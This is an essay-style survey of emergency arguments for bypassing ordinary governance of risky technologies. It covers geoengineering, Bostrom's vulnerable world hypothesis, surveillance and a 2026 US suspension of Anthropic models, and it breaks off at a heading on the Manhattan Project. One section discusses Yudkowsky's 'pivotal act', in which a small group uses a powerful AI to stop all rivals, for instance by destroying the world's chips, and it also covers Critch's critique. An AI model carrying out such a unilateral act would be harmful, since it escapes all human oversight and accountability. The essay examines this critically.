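# Emergency arguments for bypassing the ordinary governance of risky technologies

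## What the emergency argument claims

People who want to build, release or stop a risky technology sometimes argue that the danger is too urgent, or the responsible institutions too weak, for the usual rules to apply. In a recent case, the AI company Anthropic shut off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers on 12 June 2026, after the US government directed it to suspend access by foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considered the directive an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

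*Ordinary governance* means the standing laws, approvals, courts, budgets and public oversight that normally determine whether and how people build or use a technology. *Exceptional action* is a step that ordinary governance would forbid, delay or leave to someone else. The distinction can be unclear. Export control is standing law, so the June directive was ordinary in one sense, but the government was using that law in a new way. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) described a wider dispute over whether officials were creating "unwritten rules" for AI security research.

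Urgency alone does not take a case out of ordinary governance. A regulator who recalls a dangerous product the same afternoon needs no exception to the ordinary rules. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* describes three layers in EU law. Day-to-day risk regulation tries to prevent disasters, crisis management deals with large ones that happen anyway, and emergency powers apply only where crisis management proves insufficient. Even then, they are a last resort and have a time limit.

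### The premises

Advocates seldom spell the argument out. In full it needs six premises:

1. The danger is grave.
2. It is near.
3. The proposed action would avert it.
4. No lawful route is fast enough.
5. The harm done by the action, including harm to institutions, is smaller than the harm averted.
6. This actor is entitled to act.

International law recognises a similar argument, the plea of necessity. Under Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state that has broken an obligation may plead necessity only if its act was the "only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community. On its wording, this is stricter than the fifth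 premise above, because it rules out serious damage to those interests even when the benefit would be larger.

Much of the careful thinking about these premises concerns solar geoengineering, a group of proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Horton (2015), in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, defines an emergency by high risk, urgency and necessity, and finds all three partly subjective. Before anyone treats geoengineering as an emergency response, Horton wants to know whether it works, whether it is the only feasible option or adaptation would be enough, and whether the change it is meant to prevent is already irreversible. Even if the answers favor geoengineering, the political risks of declaring an emergency could outweigh the case for acting. Corbett (2022), in *The Climate Emergency and Solar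 Geoengineering*, is more sympathetic to the idea of a climate emergency but adds two conditions missing from the six premises: the authorities widely agree that the emergency exists, and it is temporary, or at least ought to be.

Nearness is hard to judge. Markusson, Ginn and colleagues (2013), in *'In case of emergency press here'*, applied the international-law test to geoengineering and found the plea difficult to make, because scientists have limited ability to predict abrupt climate change. Corbett measures nearness by how long the response takes as well as by the date of the harm, so an asteroid ten years away is already an emergency if an adequate defence takes ten years to build.

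Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, in *Climate tipping points*, put that thought into a formula. They define urgency as reaction time, τ, divided by the time left to intervene, T. Multiplied by risk, which is probability p times damage D, this gives the size of the emergency:

E = p × D × τ / T

If τ is longer than T, control is lost. For the climate, they estimate that the reaction time, the time needed to bring net emissions to zero, is at least 30 years. They think the time left to prevent some tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state) may already be close to zero. The formula explains well why a slow danger can require an early start. But E keeps rising as T falls, even after it is too late for any response to work in time, and the formula has no term for whether the proposed response works. A high value of E supports the premises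 about gravity and nearness but has no bearing on the other four.

Advocates leave the entitlement to act unstated more often than any other premise. *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (Rubenstein, 2015) suggests that scholars study emergency *claims* instead of emergencies. Particular people make these claims to particular audiences, who accept, ignore or reject them. The dangers may be real, but this approach makes clear that being right about a danger does not give an expert the authority to decide what everyone else must do about it.

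### Too little time, or institutions that will not act

There are two different reasons to think that no lawful route will work. The *emergency claim* is that a danger is grave, near and avoidable only by acting faster than ordinary governance allows. The *institutional failure claim* is that the responsible institutions are unable or unwilling to act, whether or not the danger is near.

To tell which claim someone is making, one can ask whether it would still hold if the danger were twenty years further off. The emergency claim would not, because a legislature could then take the matter up in the usual way, but the institutional failure claim would be just as strong. Supporting the emergency claim requires comparing the time until the harm with the time the lawful procedure takes, while supporting the institutional failure claim requires a record of refusals or capture and some reason to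 expect that record to continue.

In practice, people combine the two claims. Corbett makes both in calling solar geoengineering "perhaps the ultimate emergency response to climate policy failure". Some critics of the term "climate emergency" compare climate change to a chronic illness, which is serious but not an emergency. Corbett answers that wars and pandemics can also last for years, and adds that time is short partly because of the delay so far. This seems right, and it means that a long enough institutional failure can produce a real emergency by using up the time available to act.

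It is a problem when an advocate uses the urgency of an emergency to justify an exception that really rests on institutional failure. An exception made for a flood loses its justification when the water goes down, but one made because parliaments are too slow or too beholden to industry lasts until the parliaments improve. Whoever holds the exceptional power may well be the one who judges whether they have. In December 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked world leaders to declare a state of climate emergency "until carbon neutrality is reached". Corbett presumes this means decades.

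Rubenstein finds that emergency claims often discriminate against the victims of chronic bad situations. This suggests one reason why people stretch the word "emergency", since anyone with a chronic grievance has an incentive to present it as a sudden one. Governments stretch the word too. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) describes how presidents of both parties turned a US law for wartime mobilisation into a general-purpose economic tool. The publisher, the Cato Institute, is a libertarian think tank hostile to this kind of intervention. Scholars call the tendency of crisis powers to outlive the crisis a *ratchet*, and how common it is is an empirical question.

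### Four things to bypass

"Bypassing governance" covers at least four different acts, with different costs.

Some people want to skip a safety test, as when a government releases a vaccine before the final trial has finished. Skipping the test means giving up information about whether the action works and whom it hurts. Solar geoengineering may be hard to test at all. Horton reports serious doubts among researchers that it can be tested without full-scale deployment, but expects small and medium-sized field trials to answer many of the important questions.

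Others want to bypass the legislature. Shortly after Guterres spoke, US Senator Jeff Merkley urged President-elect Joe Biden to declare a climate emergency and make full use of the presidency's emergency powers. Those powers come from statutes that Congress passed, so using them need not break any law. But the president would be treating Congress's past vote for a general emergency power as a substitute for a vote for a particular climate policy.

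Public disclosure is easier to bypass, because often no rule requires it. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, they will not publish their methods. The case for secrecy is strong here, since publication could help attackers before defenders have moved to newer standards. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Still, outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. Secrecy about the rules themselves is harder to defend on those grounds. In October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many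 Open Questions* that the US had a de facto licensing system for AI models, but that the public did not know which models it covered because the administration had not released the framework. In August Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, had reported on secret safety measures and on lawmakers who called the administration's approach "ad-hoc".

The fourth kind of bypass is *extra-legal action*, in which people break or set aside the law and plead necessity. Some theorists would allow a head of government to do this in an extreme crisis and answer for it afterwards. Climate protesters have made a similar plea in criminal courts. Only this kind of bypass is illegal by definition. The other three can be legal, so showing that an action was legal does not answer a complaint that it skipped a test, a vote or a public explanation.

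People use the emergency argument both to speed up a technology and to stop one. The June directive withdrew Anthropic's models. Four months earlier, a Pentagon ultimatum had put pressure on the company in the opposite direction. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains that dispute, which involved the wartime production law and the chief executive's ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. Geoengineering divides people in the same way, since some fear a hotter planet without it and others fear the consequences of trying it. Both camps can sincerely fill in all six premises, so the form of the argument favours neither speed nor caution.

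### A way to weigh the argument

The first five premises fit into one inequality. It is a reconstruction, meant to show how the premises bear on each other, and not a formula that the parties to these disputes use. Act exceptionally only if

p × L × (e − o) > C + K

Here p is the probability of the danger and L is the loss if it comes. Exceptional action would avert a share e of that loss, and the fastest lawful route would avert a share o. C is the direct harm of the exceptional action, and K is the institutional harm, such as a bad precedent, lost trust or a weakened court. Nearness has no separate symbol because it affects o. The sooner the danger arrives, the less a slow procedure can avert.

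Suppose a danger has a probability of 0.1 and would cause a loss of 1,000. Exceptional action would avert half the loss (e = 0.5), the fastest lawful route would avert 0.4 of it, and the two harms together come to 20. Compared with doing nothing, exceptional action is worth 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50, which is more than 20, so it passes. Compared with the lawful route, it is worth only 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 10, so it fails. The danger is the same in both cases, but the result depends on whether the exception is compared with inaction or with what a determined regulator could do in the meantime. With these numbers, the exception passes only if the lawful route would avert less than 0.3 of the loss.

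Nobody published such figures in June 2026, but the dispute over the directive concerned the same quantities. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) bears on the direct harm. It cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to the model, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. On the benefit, Amazon had raised concerns about the models' security, but the security specialist Alex Stamos told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. If Stamos was right, withdrawing one company's models averted little harm. The complaint about unwritten rules belongs under K. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, which kept C down but does not show whether p was ever high.

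A very large L upsets the weighing. Raise the loss in the example from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and leave everything else alone, and the exception is now worth 10,000 against a cost of 20. It would still pass if the probability were only a little over one in 5,000. When the loss is human extinction or the end of civilisation, almost any exception passes, and it can seem pointless to argue about costs at all. Lenton and colleagues come close to this when they write of an existential threat that "no amount of economic cost-benefit analysis is going to help us". (They were calling for deep cuts in emissions, not for anyone to break the law.)

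But L multiplies e − o, and that difference can be negative. Suppose haste causes mistakes, so that the exception averts 0.39 of the loss where the lawful route would have averted 0.4. With L at 1,000,000, this adds 1,000 to the expected loss, fifty times the harms on the other side of the inequality. Enormous stakes therefore don't justify the exception by themselves, but they are a reason to examine p, e and o closely, since people in a hurry are most likely to guess these quantities. K may not stay small either, if the exception weakens the institutions that would have to deal with the next danger of the same size.

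The sixth premise is missing from the inequality. A correct sum does not show who may act on it.

### Five views and four questions

There are five competing views on when, if ever, the argument succeeds. One is that a government may use exceptional power when survival is at stake, even outside the law if necessary. Another favours racing, because delay is itself dangerous if a rival may get the technology first. Supporters of *legal emergency routes* want faster procedures, with their own conditions and limits, written into law before the emergency, which amounts to raising o in advance. Defenders of ordinary institutions would keep them in charge even in a crisis, because they think advocates of exceptions underrate both what those institutions can do and the harm of pushing them aside. Some people think private citizens, scientists or companies may act on their own when governments fail.

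Their disagreements are largely factual. They disagree about who can recognise an emergency while there is still time to act, whether skipping procedure helps or the time saved is later lost to errors and delay, and whether exceptional measures end. The last disagreement is about whether such measures lead to *reform* or *circumvention*. Reform changes ordinary governance, through its own procedures, so that the exception is no longer needed. Circumvention leaves the ordinary rules as they were, and the people who avoided them once keep avoiding them.

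## The case for exceptional power when survival is at stake

People who hold that survival can override law argue from the purpose of law. A community makes laws so that its members can live together safely, and obeying a law defeats that purpose if it would destroy the community. Better drafting can't prevent such cases, because lawmakers can't foresee every danger, and a legislature may need weeks to respond when there are only hours. They conclude that someone must be free to act outside the law. This leaves open how much that person may do, for how long, and who judges their actions.

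### Four accounts of necessity

The English philosopher John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), defined *prerogative* as the executive's power to use its own judgment in the public interest where the law gives no direction, and "sometimes even against it". He argued that the executive needs this power because legislatures are not always sitting, are too large to act quickly and cannot foresee every accident. A generally sensible law can also do harm if officials apply it rigidly. Locke's example is a law that stops people from pulling down an innocent man's house to keep a fire next door from spreading.

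Locke's test for using prerogative is the public good, a much looser standard than survival. Where no law covers a case, the executive may act only until the legislature can conveniently meet to deal with it. Locke thought the people seldom question prerogative while rulers use it for their benefit, and may restrict it by statute when it starts to hurt them. But a king who decides when parliament meets can escape its judgment. For that case Locke conceded that there is "no judge on earth" and that the people can only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance. He also saw that a justified exception can do damage later, and repeated the saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors treated the good princes' actions as precedents.

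The German jurist Carl Schmitt took the point about foresight much further in *Political Theology* (1922). He argued that the details of a true exception "cannot be anticipated", so no constitution can list in advance what will count as one or what it will require. Even a well-drafted emergency clause needs someone to judge whether its conditions hold. Schmitt therefore defined the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception." George Schwab explains in his introduction to the English translation that the sovereign also decides how to respond and whether normal conditions have returned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt thought no legal order could function without such an authority, although liberal constitutional theorists had often tried to do without one.

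Schmitt is right that someone must decide how to apply rules, but it doesn't follow that one person must make every decision or that nobody may review those decisions. A constitution can let a president declare an emergency, require parliament to vote on renewing it, and have a court rule on what the president did in the meantime. All three would be exercising judgment about an event that nobody foresaw. To show that one authority must decide everything, including when to stop, Schmitt also has to show that divided authority is too weak to survive a real crisis. That requires evidence about how governments perform, not just logic.

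Schmitt later served the Nazi regime, from 1933 to 1936. Schwab presents Schmitt's work of the 1920s as an effort to save the Weimar republic. He attributes the decision to serve the Nazis to Schmitt's belief in supporting the legally constituted authority, and writes of "truly shocking compromises", including on "the Jewish question". In a foreword to the same volume, Tracy Strong notes that Schmitt testified at Nuremberg that he had "renounced the devil" in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his support for National Socialism as the main reason the value of his work remains controversial. His career does not refute the argument about foresight, but someone who accepts his whole theory has no grounds for distinguishing between a ruler who suspends the law to save a constitution and one who suspends it to end the constitution, and so no grounds for obeying the first while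 resisting the second.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer set a much higher bar in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Deliberately attacking innocent people in war is normally forbidden, whatever the advantage. Walzer argued that a government may do it only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill, when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind. Ordinary defeat does not qualify, but Walzer thought Nazi victory did because it threatened the survival and freedom of whole peoples.

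Walzer applied the tests to the British bombing of German cities. While Britain stood nearly alone and bombers were its only means of attacking Germany, he thought the case for bombing civilians could be made. He thought it could no longer be made once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, yet most of the killing came after that. The example shows that a supreme emergency can end quickly and that the measures adopted during it can easily outlast it. Walzer also holds that even a leader who was right to override the rights of innocent people has wronged them and carries guilt for it.

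The legal scholar Oren Gross turned this idea of remaining guilt into a procedure. In 2003 he wrote that governments usually respond to emergencies either by applying the ordinary rules unchanged or by adjusting the legal system to make room for security needs. He argued that in some grave crises officials should instead go outside the law, provided they openly disclose what they have done. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the action or hold the officials to account. Officials cannot know the verdict in advance, and Gross expected this uncertainty to make them less quick to use illegal powers. He also thought this approach would distort the law less than having judges stretch it to cover whatever the government had done.

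This is probably the most attractive account of extra-legal action, because it separates the person who acts from the people who judge. It has two weak points when applied to technology. First, a public that has just escaped a danger, or believes it has, may approve almost anything, especially if those harmed were foreigners or a minority. Second, the official has to be able to explain the action. If the danger is a discovery that anyone could misuse, a full explanation would spread it, but withholding the explanation means the public must judge the action without knowing the reason for it.

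### A danger not yet discovered

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), begins with a danger that nobody has yet seen, unlike the fire in Locke's example or the enemy in Walzer's. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

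Bostrom supposes that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would then have faced a dilemma. He could not persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the knowledge. If a government banned nuclear physics, the excluded physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. After a few cities were destroyed, the authorities might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this "the optimistic scenario". In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

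The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

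1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory from doing something highly illegal.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are involved.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

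Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could exploit these conditions.

| Type of vulnerability | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups gain an easy means of mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to do enormous harm | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
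| Type 2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight harm, and the harms add up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases |
| Type 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that well-meaning people misjudge | An experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

Physicists have analyzed the Type 0 example and found it extremely improbable, but such analysis can be wrong. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

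Bostrom considers milder remedies before he turns to drastic ones. He thinks stopping technological development everywhere would itself be a catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can delay the danger, but this is not a lasting solution where protection is much harder than destruction. Restricting materials does not work if the ingredients are already everywhere, nor does deterrence work against people willing to die.

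Changing people's motives also does less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to destroy civilisation, would cut Type 1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destroyers a future technology would require. If the number is somewhere between one and a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the group saves civilisation only if the threshold falls between the group's old size and its new one. That interval spans about 0.3 of a factor of ten, which is 5 per cent of a range of six factors of ten, or 10 per cent of a range of three.

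This leaves policing and governance. To prevent a Type 1 disaster, a state would have to watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing one. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is an undeterrable destroyer, or over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. His example of sufficient surveillance is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck that continuously uploads video and sound. Software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it flags and can send police or drones. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He called the device a "freedom tag", an Orwellian name meant to remind readers how governments could use it.

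Domestic surveillance would not stop a state from launching a first strike, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even make wars between states worse. Type 2a dangers require a global authority that can inspect states and forbid them to use the technology. Such an authority might also have to compel states to police their own citizens. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused surveillance because its constitution protected privacy would put everyone else at risk. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Domestic surveillance and a global authority together would handle most vulnerabilities, but not a Type 0 case, in which even well-coordinated governments would have chosen to go ahead.

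Bostrom presents the hypothesis as one reason to build capacities for surveillance and global governance, though readers often take him to be recommending them. He says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards its truth as "an open question", but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the downsides of these capacities, because people already know them well, and he offers no judgment on whether the benefits outweigh them. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking materials in biology laboratories and background checks for some of their staff.

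### An emergency with no last day

Bostrom argues that the capacity to use exceptional powers has to exist before anyone knows which danger it is for, because waiting until a black ball appears may leave too little time. A laboratory might publish a result in a journal, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. The time available to respond could be hours or days, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Treaties take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, but after decades of effort they had agreed to only limited disarmament.

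A danger with no clear end changes the emergency argument more than its advocates usually acknowledge. Locke's executive acts until the legislature can meet. In Walzer's account the permission lapses when the danger is no longer imminent, and in Gross's the public judges the official after the act. In the vulnerable world Bostrom describes, there may never be such a moment. He allows that a vulnerability can close, for example if someone invents an affordable defence, but if no defence is possible, the world becomes "permanently vulnerable". Even after one vulnerability closes, new inventions could create others. A government could therefore report every year, honestly, that no catastrophe had happened and that its emergency powers were as necessary as ever.

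Suppose the chance of drawing a black ball is one in a thousand each year, a figure chosen only for illustration because nobody knows the real one. No single year would look like an emergency, but the chance of at least one black ball would be about 10 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent over a thousand years. The case for exceptional power would then depend on the danger being persistent, not on its being near. But if a worldwide system of control had the same yearly chance of falling into the hands of someone who could never be removed, that risk would add up at the same rate. Unlike an exception that lasts a month, the system would have to remain safe for as long as the urn contained black balls.

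Bostrom tries to soften the conclusion by suggesting that governments could build the means of surveillance in advance and leave most of it switched off. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez against this idea. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials used scrupulously, and only with a warrant, for many years. Even then, Sanchez argued, the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people ever gained control of it. Bostrom accepts that a standby system is "turnkey totalitarianism", and that building it is risky even if nobody intends to activate it.

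### What the critics dispute

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected to leaving aside the downsides of more governance. Researchers have long known that more governance brings both benefits and harms. Hanson argued that if Bostrom looks to the far future for new benefits, someone should look equally hard for new harms. He also invoked the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law. It may be very hard to weigh an extreme, unlikely scenario that favours more governance against one that favours less.

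Hanson also questioned the belief, held by many people in the technology world, that small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series that showed this for guns, poisons, germs, hacking or anything else. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The deadliest weapons had become far deadlier up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

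Bostrom's defenders can reply that the hypothesis doesn't require a trend, because a black ball is a sudden discontinuity and the record before it might look flat. The reply is logically fair, but if a flat record is compatible with the hypothesis, the record doesn't support it either, and the probability rests on judgment about technologies that do not exist. Since Bostrom ties the strength of his reason to that probability, the missing data weaken the practical case without refuting the hypothesis. Evidence of how much a particular new tool helps an untrained person would be more useful here than the history of weapons.

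In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković questions Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Engineers develop technologies step by step from earlier ones, so the next ball need not come as a complete surprise. He proposes mapping the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to find the black balls and avoid drawing them. He argues that the number of technologies does not make this hopeless, just as a mechanic does not despair because a car has thousands of parts. Bostrom had partly anticipated this idea, suggesting that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour. But a good map of ways to destroy civilisation would be extremely dangerous, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk by spreading such information. Someone would have to keep the map secret,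 which brings back the problem of unaccountable power on a smaller scale.

Ćirković also argues that repression creates the people whom surveillance is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how often it happens. And if, as Bostrom estimates, halving the number of would-be destroyers removes only 5 or 10 per cent of Type 1 risk, then a regime that doubled their number would add only a modest amount.

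The most serious objection is that concentrated power is itself a catastrophic risk. Bostrom makes much of this argument himself. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, there might be no country left where people could try something else. In an endnote, he considers rulers willing to kill a large part of their own population. Today that would usually provoke revolt and wreck the economy, but automated police and robot workers could remove those restraints.

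Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent bodies to give permission before the system would operate, and could show officials only the information they legitimately needed. He also argues that governments that build carefully in calm times might forestall a much worse crash programme, which a frightened public would demand after the first disaster. In his scenario of cheap nuclear bombs, he expects strong support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter once a few great cities had been destroyed. This argument for building early is the best on his side, and it requires little trust in governments as long as the safeguards survive. Bostrom admits that whether anyone could achieve those safeguards in practice needs further study, and that even an uncorrupted system might inspire copies elsewhere without the same protections.

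Bostrom set his threshold for devastation well below extinction. The loss of 15 per cent of the world's people would be worse than both world wars, but the world could recover from it, whereas a global tyranny that nobody could overthrow might never end. By Bostrom's own definition, permanently blighting humanity's future is an existential catastrophe, while the loss of 15 per cent need not be. In the inequality set out earlier, the institutional harm K could therefore be larger than the loss L. Many people who worry about existential risk care most about permanent harm, which gives them a particular reason to be wary of exceptional power.

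### One group acting for everyone

Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose stabilisation on everyone else in a dire emergency, so he does not insist on a treaty or a world parliament. Some people who fear advanced AI have considered giving a similar emergency role to a much smaller group.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expected that within about two years of the first group being able to build an AI capable of destroying the world, several others would be able to as well. A careful group could not save anyone by refraining, or by building a safe system and leaving it idle, because a careless group would follow. Somebody would therefore have to use a powerful AI to carry out a *pivotal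 act*, a large action that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was a system that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He offered it as a rough measure of the power required and said he would not choose that act himself. He also argued that no weak and obviously safe system could carry out a pivotal act.

Each step is understandable if one accepts that a single failure anywhere means extinction. But the plan lacks every check that the earlier theorists relied on. No legislature could reverse the act afterwards, and the public could not punish a group that controls the most powerful technology in existence unless the group consented. Success also requires an AI that is extremely capable and reliably obedient, and Yudkowsky himself thought nobody knew how to build one. If the attempt is more likely to cause the disaster than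 to prevent it, e − o is negative, and higher stakes strengthen the case against acting.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, had criticised such plans in April 2022. His essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* is about what happens years before any act, when a group only intends one. A project that means to shut down all its rivals by force has to recruit people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions notice and stop cooperating. Trust also suffers inside the group. As it grows, members know each other less well and begin to see a newcomer who doubts the plan as a possible traitor. If the group does obtain a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. That haste could cause the catastrophe the group had formed to prevent.

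Critch objected to the inference that because the world must change course, one group must change it alone. His objection leaves room for stopping the spread of dangerous AI, since many people and institutions could do so together, for instance if developers gave governments the evidence and monitoring tools to enforce limits. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's assumptions can answer that this is too slow, and that damaged trust matters little compared with extinction. Critch did not test his predictions about how organisations behave, but they do not depend on the danger being small. Suspicion between rivals shortens the time each thinks it has, so a group that plans a pivotal act may help create the emergency it later uses to justify that act.

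Yudkowsky's public proposals since then have relied on governments. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exemption for militaries. States would track sales of advanced chips and enforce the limits on everyone, bombing a data centre that broke them if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war. He was proposing that states enforce a rule they had announced beforehand, as they enforce other laws and treaties, but critics read this as a call to violence. Yudkowsky has said repeatedly that he opposes violence by private individuals.

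He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the same position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They called for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI, with monitoring of advanced chips and force as a last resort. In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training and verify that members complied.

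A treaty of this kind would answer part of the objection about who is entitled to act. Governments that sign have agreed to the rule and the inspections, and their parliaments can debate it first, so for them it would count as *reform*. But an air strike on a country that never signed would rest on necessity alone, and international law would require that the strike not seriously impair that country's essential interests.

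## The case for racing when a rival may get there first

Supporters of racing start from a known competitor, whereas Bostrom started from a danger nobody had seen. They argue that if a rival is already building the technology, holding back won't stop it from being built and will let the rival, which may have fewer scruples, get it first. Every month a government spends on hearings, safety tests or budget debates then helps the rival. In the inequality set out earlier, the rival's progress lowers o, the share of the loss that lawful procedure can avert, because the rival won't wait for the procedure to finish.

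One can accept the argument for racing without accepting Schmitt's theory of sovereignty, and its conditions are easier to meet than those of Walzer's supreme emergency because no attack need be imminent. But the argument depends on how far the rival has got, which is hard to know at the time. Historians can now determine this for the case that advocates cite most often, the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War.

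### From a letter to an industry

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within a few months physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, then working in the United States, drafted a warning for Albert Einstein to sign. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to Franklin Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". The evidence about Germany was slight. Einstein reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and suggested this might be because a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American research.

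An adviser delivered the letter on 11 October 1939, and Roosevelt set up a committee with $6,000 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) attributes the decision to his belief that the country could not risk letting Hitler alone possess such bombs.

A very small group decided to go further. On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, briefed Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace, and Roosevelt decided to speed up the work. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Roosevelt also created a Top Policy Group to guide it, which included Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's own account of the project, reports that Wallace, Stimson, Bush and a Budget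 Bureau official met on 16 December 1941 and approved Bush's plans, with two other members of the group absent. The Army took charge the following June.

The project's legal powers came mostly from statutes that Congress had passed for the wider war. The First War Powers Act, of December 1941, loosened the rules on government contracts. The U.S. Congress' *Second War Powers Act* (1942) let the government acquire land for military purposes, by condemnation if necessary, and the Army used condemnation to clear farms for its plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. According to the Manhattan District's *Priorities Program*, the project obtained supplies through national production controls that dated from June 1940. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, received written authority under the war powers only in April 1944, backdated to September 1942. His deputy had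 been about to sign a large contract with the chemical company Du Pont when someone noticed that the deputy had no written authority for one so big.

### Hiding the money

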